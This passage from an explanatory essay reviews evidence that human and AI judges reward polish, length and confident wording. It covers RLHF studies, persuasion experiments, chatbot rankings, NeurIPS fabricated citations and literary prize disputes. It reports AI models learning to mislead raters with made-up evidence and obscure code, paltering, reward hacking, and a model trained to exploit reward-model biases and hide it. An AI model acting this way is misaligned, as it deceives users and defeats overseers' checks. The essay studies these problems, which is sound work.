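Part of the problem is that the models judged how well each proposal answered the question it responded to, although the instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on this. The models did this especially when both proposals responded to the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different questions. If its overall score of 60% was calculated in the same way, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs. Random guessing would get about 9, so the model seems to have consistently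 preferred proposals that the researchers liked less. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

Changing the order of the two proposals also shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Soumik found almost no such position bias when newer judges compared identical answers. Perhaps the bias returns when a judge has to choose between different texts and can't tell which is better.

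The low scores are not evidence that polished prose misled the models. One model wrote all the proposals, so they probably differ little in polish, and a judge that normally relies on polish would have little basis for choosing between them. A more direct test would be to have an LLM rewrite the proposal that researchers liked less in a more impressive style, then check whether the models' accuracy falls further.

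The researchers' preferences are an imperfect standard too. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *TASTE* objects that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Nobody carried out the proposals as part of the study, so it can't show whose favorites would have led to better research.

### How the designs compare with Sokal's

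| Test | Number of trials | Comparison | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokal's hoax | 1 article at 1 journal | None | People were the judges |
| Rewritten papers (Baumann and colleagues) | 60 papers in each of 24 conditions | The same paper before rewriting | For the original versions only |
| Bixonimania | 1 disease, 2 preprints and 2 blog posts | None | None, though some scientists cited a preprint |
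| Polish exam (Karp and colleagues) | Answers by 3 models | The committee's marks for the same answers | The official committee |
| TASTE (Baig and colleagues) | 92 pairs | Order reversed, question hidden | About 77% agreement |

Bixonimania is the closest to Sokal's hoax. It proves that the failure can happen, but the false university, the scientific format and the lack of other information about the disease were all present at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. The rewriting experiment has the best controls for measuring how changing a document affects its score, and the exam and TASTE have the best human comparisons.

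Researchers could also use an AI reviewer to separate the effect of Sokal's profession from that of his politics. They could give it his article under the name of a physicist or a literary critic, with the political message intact or reversed, using a new session for each of the four versions. Adding a clear, well-argued article in the same four versions would show whether the name and the politics raise both articles' scores equally or raise the nonsense article's score more.

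## People rating AI answers, and models trained on those ratings

Baumann and colleagues told an LLM to raise the scores of 60 conference papers, and it did. RLHF could teach a model to get higher scores from human raters without being told to. Several experiments have measured what sways people who judge AI answers, and a few have compared models before and after training on human approval.

### Longer explanations and confident wording

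*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation if its answer is right. The 301 participants read exam or trivia questions with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Few knew enough about the exam subjects to check the answers.

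With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have put more confidence in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which the participants never saw, were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. For the exam questions, participants also gave their own answers with the model's help. They agreed with the model in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

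A second experiment varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version stated only the model's level of confidence, without reasons. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They favored the right answer 54% of the time when given long explanations and 57% when given no reasons.

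The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Some of the participants' overconfidence may therefore have come from a fair guess about how such models usually perform, though that wouldn't explain why length mattered.

People were also less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". This is reasonable if the wording reflects the model's chance of being right, but in this experiment the researchers assigned the wording regardless of the answer. In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

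Training on preferences could weaken that useful link between wording and accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), people preferred more assertive answers, and assertiveness distorted their judgments about which answers contained errors. Their overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error, but factual mistakes and inconsistency counted too little. Although the 2023 models are obsolete, this result is about the people who rated their answers.

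### Poems that are easy to understand

Raters may also favor writing because it is easy to understand. In a 2024 experiment published in *Scientific Reports*, 696 people who were not poetry experts rated ten poems on 14 qualities, using a seven-point scale. Five of the poems were by well-known poets, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five in imitation of such poets. The AI poems scored about a point higher for overall quality. They were also rated more profound and more meaningful, and they scored higher on every other quality except originality.

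*Technologies of Literature*, an essay by literary scholars, objects that the readers were not experts, that the researchers chose the categories in advance, and that people preferred the AI poems because the poems were easier to understand. It quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who found "not a single thought, or metaphor, or phrase" of any originality or interest in the fifty AI poems from which the researchers drew their five.

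These objections limit what the experiment shows about poetry, but they make it more relevant to training. Developers also collect ratings from people who aren't experts, often on criteria set in advance. Enjoying an accessible poem isn't a mistake, but a model trained on these ratings would learn to write accessible poems, and a developer who wanted the kind Davis admires would need different raters. The size of the preference also depends heavily on which poems the researchers happened to draw, since there were only five on each side.

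### Persuasion and accuracy

Political persuasion is a better test than poetry because researchers can check a model's claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a political position, and participants reported how much they agreed with it before and after the conversation.

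Models persuaded people most when they made many factual claims. A prompt that emphasized facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. It also made the claims less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. The number of claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25, so conversations contained roughly twice as many true claims but at least four times as many false ones.

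The false claims may have been a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against human persuaders, including world-champion debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.89 against 0.75, where 1 is perfect prediction), though the difference is uncertain with so few groups. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

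Students could tell that Dr. Fox's empty lecture had taught them nothing, but when people feel they have learned something, they seem unable to tell from that feeling whether the claims they heard were true.

Participants in these experiments were forming opinions rather than grading answers, and a rater told to look for errors might notice more of them. But raters usually judge an answer immediately, when persuasion is strongest. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the average effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on the 100-point scale.

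### How selection turns a small bias into a large one

A bias that hardly affects a single rating can have a large effect when a developer uses ratings to pick the best of many answers. Suppose a rater gives each answer the score

S = Q + bP

where Q is the answer's quality, P is its polish and b is how much polish sways the rater. Let Q and P be independent of each other and follow standard normal curves, so that both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With b = 0.5, the rater is fairly good and would choose the better of two answers about 85% of the time.

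Now suppose the developer keeps only the highest-scoring of n answers. Let m(n) be the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal curve. The winning answer then has, on average,

quality = m(n) / √(1 + b²)

polish = b × m(n) / √(1 + b²)

| Answers to choose from | Winner's quality, unbiased rater | Winner's quality, b = 0.5 | Winner's polish, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
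| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 1.12 |

The rater's bias stays the same, but the winning answer gets more polished as the rater chooses from more answers. With 100 to choose from, the average winner is more polished than about 87% of all answers, although polish adds nothing to quality. The biased rater still gets about nine-tenths of the improvement in quality that an unbiased rater would.

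The example assumes that quality and polish are unrelated and vary equally, and that the rater applies the same bias every time without random error. If good answers tend to be polished, the loss is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between quality and polish, the winner's quality would be 2.37. Using many raters helps only if their biases differ enough to cancel out, because averaging doesn't remove a bias they share.

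The loss is larger when polish is easier to produce than quality. A model can add a confident phrase or an extra paragraph to almost any answer, but it may not be able to solve a hard problem. We can represent this by giving polish a standard deviation of 2, twice that of quality. The winner out of 100 then has a quality of only 1.77 and a polish of 3.55, and half of its lead in score comes from polish.

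Training can have a larger effect than selection because it changes the answers the model writes next time. Once the model can't make its answers more correct, it can raise its score only by making them more polished.

Hackenburg and colleagues used this kind of selection in their 2025 experiments. They trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, an LLM wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. With two open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Accuracy would not have changed if it were unrelated to persuasiveness, as the example assumed, so that assumption didn't quite hold here. Selection had much less effect on commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

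### Raters before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch. They trained small models (about 7 billion parameters) on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

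The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge whether the models' answers were right, with a bonus for correct verdicts. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. For reading, the researchers trained one version of the model with a general reward model, based on votes from Arena, and another with a reward model built for the task. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

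| Task and reward | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF raised raters' approval of the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the answers were right. With the task-specific reward model, raters judged correctness less accurately than chance. They spent at least as long on answers from the RLHF-trained models, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. Models trained on actual correctness did improve, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

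The reading model learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. The programming model's code became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow it relied on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. So a model can win approval without becoming more polished, if its output is obscure enough to hide errors from raters' checks.

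### A flaw in the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the reading experiment and found that its setup had made honest improvement nearly impossible. The code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

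Chandna's team gave both the answering model and the reward model the full text, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the answering model reason before answering. Training with the general reward model then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, the answering model had almost no way to improve the quality of its answers and the reward model had no way to detect an improvement, so only persuasiveness could raise the score.

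Wen and colleagues' measurements of people are still valid. Their raters had the whole passage, and they approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. The reading results show what can happen when neither the model nor its reward model has the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. But they no longer show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a competent developer would try to avoid such a setup. Developers may still face that lack of information without any bug in their code, for example when a model answers research questions that its raters can't check.

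The critique by Chandna and colleagues also has gaps. They corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests with people. They also restored the missing information in two steps. With Llama 3.1 but still without the full passages, training no longer lowered accuracy, and they conclude that reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better, had disappeared. But accuracy stayed close to chance while the reward rose, much as Wen's team had reported.

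The programming result is less affected, because the code cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions. However, the reward came from two simple tests, not human ratings. The result shows that training against weak checks produces programs that pass weak checks, including weak checks by people who had no part in the training.

### Machine Bullshit and its index

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), the paper that looks for empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering and unverified claims in AI answers, also measures whether a model's claims follow its own estimates of the truth. Its Bullshit Index is

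BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to a statement in a multiple-choice question, y is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false, and r is the correlation between the two. The index is near 0 for a model that calls statements true when it assigns them a high probability. It is also near 0 for a model that consistently lies, because r is then close to −1 and the index ignores its sign. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its probability estimates, which is roughly what Frankfurt meant by indifference to the truth.

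The paper compared versions of Llama before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. In its main test, the model advised shoppers who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G, and the researchers controlled what information it had about the cheapest product. When that product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the model had no information either way, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the product did have the feature, it rose from 87.5% to 97.8%. After training, the model claimed the feature far more often overall, and its claims distinguished much less well between products that had it and products that didn't.

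The index rose by 0.285. The paper concludes that the model had stopped reporting the truth more than it had lost track of it. The rise isn't fully separate evidence, because a model that learns to say yes to nearly everything will have a high index whatever the reason.

All four kinds of bullshit became more common, both with shoppers and in a broader set of 2,400 AI assistant scenarios. The last two columns of the table show the estimated effect of each kind on the quality of shoppers' decisions. A negative number means shoppers chose worse.

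| | Increase with shoppers | Increase in broader scenarios | Effect on decisions before RLHF | Effect on decisions after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Empty rhetoric, the closest of the four types to pseudo-profound statements, did shoppers no measurable harm. After training, the most harmful type was paltering, which means misleading people with true but carefully selected facts. A shopper can ignore flowery praise of a phone, but a true fact about it gives no sign that something is missing.

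An AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, assigned these labels. It agreed with the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the human raters hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03 to 0.18). This low agreement makes the exact figures doubtful and suggests that developers can't count on ordinary raters to mark such language down consistently.

The much smaller increases outside the shop suggest that the effect depends on what training rewards. These small models learned to satisfy shoppers who hadn't yet found out whether the product suited them. A developer who also rewarded accuracy, or who waited until shoppers had used the product before rewarding the model, would probably see a smaller effect.

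### Does the model know what it is doing?

People who say that models exploit their raters may mean that raters have a bias, that training pushes models toward answers the bias favors, or that a model knows about the bias and uses it deliberately.

The evidence that raters have such biases is strong. Longer explanations raised people's confidence across three models and two kinds of question, and a separate study found that people prefer assertive answers. It is less clear how large these biases are in experts who have time to check.

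There is moderate evidence that training on people's ratings leads models to exploit weaknesses in the raters' judgment. The selection example shows that this requires no intent, only a reward that favors the wrong thing and a model whose answers vary. *Machine Bullshit* gives the clearest comparison of models before and after training, and *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* offers preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than it should. But these studies used small or old models and often a single, simple reward. Nobody has shown how much of the effect remains in the best current models, whose developers use many rewards at once. Heilig's conjecture that models learn literary nonsense from AI judges describes the same process with AI raters instead of human ones, and it has less evidence.

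There is little evidence that ordinary training leads models to fool raters knowingly. To show that it does, researchers would need to find that a model predicts what will fool its rater and chooses its words for that reason. The models in *Machine Bullshit* made claims that their own internal estimates didn't support, but this doesn't show that they expected the claims to fool shoppers.

Wen and colleagues used a probe, which reads a model's internal numbers, to look for deception in their programming model. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on Wen's model it did little better than chance. Perhaps nothing inside the model marked its programs as wrong, or perhaps the probe can't detect this kind of deception. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model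 Organism*, released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and hides this, but developers had trained it to do both.

The distinction affects what a developer should do. If a model exploits raters' bias unknowingly, because training rewarded it, better ratings should remove the behavior. A model that exploits the bias knowingly might behave well with careful raters and keep exploiting careless ones.

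### Maynard's Trojan horse and the replies to it

In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) argues that AI may get past people's usual checks on what they are told, even if nobody intends it and every answer is accurate. Maynard draws on work by Sperber and others on epistemic vigilance, the habit of watching what others tell us for reasons to doubt it. People notice hesitation, self-interest or a poor track record, and without such signs they tend to accept what they hear.

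In people, fluent speech on a hard subject usually takes knowledge, and patient help takes effort. An LLM produces both almost effortlessly. Maynard calls these qualities "honest non-signals" because the model really is fluent and helpful, but its fluency isn't evidence of knowledge. People have learned to discount easy claims from advertisers, who plainly want to sell something. An LLM's fluency is just as easy to produce, but it doesn't look easy and comes with no obvious motive.

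Maynard describes three more ways AI can get past users' vigilance. A model can seem both warm and competent although it has nothing at stake. Users may ask it whether an argument is good, and so rely on it for judgment as well as research. And RLHF can make models agree with users without the calculation that exposes a human flatterer.

The essay *Honest Non-Signals* (2026) adds the example of apologies. Claude correctly said that one circle was larger in an altered optical illusion, but when the author suggested that this was the familiar illusion with equal circles, Claude apologized and changed its answer. A person who backs down like that has usually found a mistake, so a rater could easily take the apology as evidence that the first answer was wrong.

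Maynard acknowledges that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly and cites the strongest general objection to it. According to the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, most attempts at mass persuasion fail because people are skeptical of unfamiliar claims. People learned to distrust advertising within decades, and they may learn to distrust fluent AI too. In the poetry experiment, telling readers that an AI had written a poem lowered their ratings by about 0.8 points out of 7. This is a kind of vigilance, but falsely labeling human poems as AI-written also lowered their ratings.

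A different reply is that people may have reasons to rely on AI. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) proposes that they turn to AI selectively, when they think human advisers are biased or unreliable. Their trust would then come from vigilance. But people can have good reasons to distrust one adviser and still choose a worse one, and the same paper cites evidence that fluent answers often reduce vigilance.

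Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study is the best experimental challenge. Their AI normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly. When they limited it to the length and speed of a human debater, it was no more persuasive than elite debaters who had practiced against it. It was presumably still fluent and polite, so those qualities alone gave it no advantage over skilled people. Emphatic wording didn't explain the AI's usual lead either, and the amount of information seems to have mattered most.

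A modified version of Maynard's idea could still fit this result. A person who can produce dozens of relevant factual claims in a few minutes probably knows the subject, but an LLM can produce them whether or not they are true. Listeners who take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case would be relying on another cue that an AI can easily produce. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this explanation, but their data can't distinguish it from the possibility that each additional claim persuades people a little more.

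Nor is the problem wholly new, since the educators who heard Dr. Fox had no more warning than the user of a chatbot.

Maynard expects vigilance to hold up better when people know that a decision matters, compare sources or have expert knowledge. Raters who compare two answers for pay might therefore be misled less often than casual users. But Wen and colleagues' raters earned more for correct verdicts and could check the answers, and they still approved more wrong answers after the model's training. A direct test would give people the same mixture of true and false answers from an AI and from an equally fluent human expert, and separately vary who they believe wrote them. If Maynard is right, people should catch fewer errors when the answers come from the AI. If they miss just as many from the expert, the problem is how people judge fluent writing in general.

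## Evidence from public rankings, peer review and literary prizes

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the texts and set up the test. Conference reviewers, prize juries and users who vote in chatbot rankings judge real work, and their decisions affect careers and sales. Several disputes in 2025 and 2026 were about whether such judges had rewarded style, failed to check the work, or simply made a choice that others disliked.

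### How votes become a ranking

The operator of Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, turns users' votes into scores with the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula. The probability that answer A beats answer B becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−[β(A) − β(B) + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …]))

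Here β is a model's strength, each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or number of headings, and γ is that feature's estimated link with winning. If a model wins mainly when its answers are longer, the length term accounts for some of its wins and its β falls.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length mattered far more than formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, gives a coefficient of 0.238 for length, compared with 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold type. If two models are otherwise evenly matched, the answer that is longer by one standard deviation, with the difference in length measured relative to their combined length, would win about 56% of the time.

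Tone was also linked to votes. Answers that an AI classifier labeled "very positive" beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers beat "negative" ones just as often. But "very negative" answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The operator's example of a very negative answer correctly rejects a nonsense question about transporting Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, so a label for tone can pick up differences in substance.

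Other public rankings show similar patterns. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of comparisons, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a ranking run by the French government. The table shows how adjusting for style changed some models' positions in the two rankings.

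| Ranking | Model | Original rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |
| Compar:IA, July 2026 | Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |
| | GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |

Small effects on single votes can produce these large changes in rank because many models have similar scores. In the French data, an answer with one standard deviation more bold type had 19% higher odds of winning when the researchers adjusted only for formatting and for which model wrote the answer. When they also adjusted for length and language, the figure fell to 11%, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 53%. The full adjustment still moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

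Long answers also tend to have more headings, lists and bold type, so the data can't cleanly separate the effects of length and formatting. A model's adjusted rank therefore depends on which features the operator includes. In the researchers' analysis, which used somewhat different data from the live ranking, adjusting for formatting alone raised GPT-5.3 from 45th place to 27th. Adjusting for length and language features as well raised it 43 places in total.

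### Whether the adjustment removes bias or quality

Voters may like bold type for its own sake, or better models may organize their answers better. If the second explanation is right, adjusting for formatting removes some of the quality that the ranking should measure. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covered 38 of the models. Its correlation with the original ranking was 0.72, compared with 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but each drop was small enough to be due to chance. These comparisons give no reason to think the adjusted ranking is more accurate, though it may look more plausible to someone who expects GPT-5.3 to lead.

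Formatting also mattered less in longer conversations. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold type was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when users voted after a single question, but only 3% higher odds when they had asked several. Perhaps voters rely less on appearance once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. But users decide whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

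Merit clearly explains some of the votes. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, found that Arena's voters tend to prefer models with high benchmark scores. In Caoui's economic model, greater intelligence accounts for 61% of the benefit that the average user gained from new models between 2024 and 2025, and qualities such as tone and formatting account for most of the rest. For coding, intelligence accounts for a larger share, 71%.

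Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings to AI developers, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, a user preferred an answer that wrongly treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Random votes would produce about as much disagreement, so this result is hard to reconcile with Caoui's unless most of the checked votes were between answers of similar quality.

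Voters also have little reason to spend time checking, since nobody pays them for a correct choice. A record of what each voter looked up would help show whether they make mistakes because they don't check. An operator could isolate the effect of formatting by showing some voters, chosen at random, the same answer without its headings and bold type. Li and colleagues hoped to run randomized trials in 2024, and Zilinskas and colleagues still recommend them.

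### What developers gain from the votes

A high rank is good publicity, so developers have an incentive to build models that voters like. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena that differed from the one it released. Arena's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator added the released version to the ranking and tightened its rules. The customized version was among the models that fell when the operator adjusted for style and tone.

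*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that Arena's rules favored a few large developers, who could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. One developer had tested 27. If 27 equally good versions differed in score only by luck, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Willison notes that some of the paper's authors had a stake because they had entered their own models in the ranking.

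The operator, LMArena, disputed several of the paper's claims. According to The Decoder, it said that it ranks only the version a developer releases, and denied that testing more versions automatically gives an advantage. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena added that the selection bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. It also promised to mark the scores of heavily tested models as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a similar "preliminary" label from September 2025.

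New votes correct for luck but not for style. If a developer picks the version with the friendliest or longest answers, new voters will probably like it for the same reason, and its score will stay high. This is the selection effect described in the previous section, except that the developer is choosing between whole models instead of single answers.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the style adjustment. In August 2025 it made the unadjusted ranking the default for search because style seemed to affect those votes differently. In May 2026 it began correcting for two more biases in votes from ongoing chats. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the earlier answers in the chat came from the same company.

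### Fabricated citations at NeurIPS

Arena's voters are mostly anonymous volunteers, but experts also miss errors that a quick search would reveal. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, at least three reviewers read each submission. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that the company GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers accepted in 2025 and found over 100 fabricated citations in at least 53 of them. Some cited papers or authors that didn't exist, such as "John Smith" and "Jane Doe", while others altered the details of real papers. GPTZero sells software that checks citations, so it had an interest in finding many, but it says a person confirmed each one.

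The conference's board replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper. Authors might, for example, have given an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. The board also said it had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, so the reviewers of these papers either didn't look up the citations or didn't report what they found.

A fabricated reference looks like any other entry in a long list, so a reviewer can overlook it without thinking better of the paper. Showing that the fake citations impressed reviewers would require evidence that they raised the papers' scores, which GPTZero's count doesn't provide.

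Workload is a likely explanation, since submissions rose from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025. Reviewers are volunteers and gain little from checking references. Some of the papers may also have deserved acceptance despite the errors. The reviews would show whether anyone praised the use of earlier research or complained about a missing source. Running the same check on rejected papers would also help. If fabricated citations were much more common in those papers, reviewers may have caught many of the fabrications, or noticed other faults in papers with careless references.

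### The physics paper based on GPT-5's work

An alleged error in a physics journal was harder to find, because nobody could detect it by looking up a reference. The physicist Steve Hsu announced that *Physics Letters B* had published his article based on original work by GPT-5. Woit's physics blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* reports that another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, studied the paper and eventually concluded that it was wrong. Oppenheim warned of more papers that "pass peer review because they look technically correct" and whose sophisticated mathematics makes the results seem impressive.

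Woit calls the paper nonsense, but the post's commenters disagree about that word. One considers it too harsh and says Oppenheim didn't mean it. Another defends it because the paper uses a test for something other than what it claims to show. The post doesn't include a reply from Hsu. A commenter says Hsu explained the AI's role in a separate paper, but complains that the journal article mentions only minor help from the AI.

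If the objection is correct, the paper contained a mistaken argument rather than empty prose. Oppenheim needed time to find the problem, so a referee could have missed it without being dazzled by the mathematics. The referees may also have been short of time, or have understood the objection and still thought the idea worth publishing. Woit points out that Hsu is an AI entrepreneur with a motive to promote AI physics, but this motive would explain only why he wrote the paper, not why the journal accepted it. The referees' reports would show whether they had checked the disputed step. Other specialists could also check it without knowing that an AI was involved. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the case is weak evidence about the quality of current AI physics.

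### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

Literary judges have no calculation to check. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is for unpublished fiction and is free to enter. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports 7,806 entries for the 2026 prize. Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad, won with "The Serpent in the Grove" after a review rejected allegations that an AI wrote it.

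The Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) describes how the prize was judged. A group of readers from across the Commonwealth prepared a longlist, and a panel of literary experts from each region chose the winners. At least seven people read each winning story. The judges didn't know the writers' names, so a famous name can't have influenced them. The organizers used neither AI judges nor AI detectors, partly because they didn't want to give unpublished work to a detector without the writers' consent.

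In May, the judges named Nazir's story the Caribbean winner and praised its "lyrical precision" and the "confidence and restraint of its voice". Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that readers then alleged online that an AI had written it. They cited the verdict of Pangram, an AI detector, and features such as frequent dashes. *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude, which judged it "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Pangram also flagged two other regional winners.

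All three writers defended their work. Nazir said the story was his own and that health problems make him dictate to speech-to-text software. Sharon Aruparayil told The Independent that her story "has had only human hands and eyes on it". John Edward DeMicoli argued in WhosWho.mt's *Documentary evidence carries far greater weight* (2026) that records of how he wrote his story were better evidence than a detector's result. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, adds that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English.

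The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month interviewing the regional winners and examining drafts, notes and time-stamped files. On 22 June it said it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories", and on 30 June it named Nazir the overall winner. *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize. The Guardian Nigeria's *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that the foundation stands by the result but has postponed opening the next competition until January 2027 while it reviews the rules.

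Even if the allegations had been true, they would have been weak evidence that the judges fell for empty text. An AI can write a story with a coherent plot and striking images, and a human can write empty sentences, so knowing who wrote a story isn't enough to judge whether it means anything. Detectors are designed only to identify whether an AI wrote the text.

Some critics did question the prose itself. According to Global Voices, the scholar James O'Sullivan found aphorisms with "the cadence of profundity but little real meaning", though he accepted that Nazir might have written them. The novelist Kevin Jared Hosein thought the metaphors served neither the characters nor the narrative. These criticisms come closer to calling the writing pseudo-profound, but the critics were reading a story that many people had already called AI-written. Haverals and Martin found in an experiment that people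 think less of the same text when it is labelled as AI-written.

The judges may simply have thought it was the best story, and the chair of the panel, Louise Doughty, continued to praise it as "poetic and deeply moving". Workload could have affected the first cut from nearly 8,000 entries, but it explains the final choice less convincingly. The critic Lina Abushouk suggests that literary institutions have come to expect a certain style from postcolonial fiction and reward it. The readers' notes and scores from each round could help separate these explanations, particularly if they showed whether judges had discussed what the disputed sentences meant. Readers who hadn't heard of the dispute could also judge the story alongside others from the shortlist.

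A similar dispute followed the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing. The trustees reviewed the winning story, by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, after a suggestion of AI use, and confirmed the award in November, according to the Caine Prize's *Press* page. *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that the trustees cleared him.

### What large numbers of real judgments add

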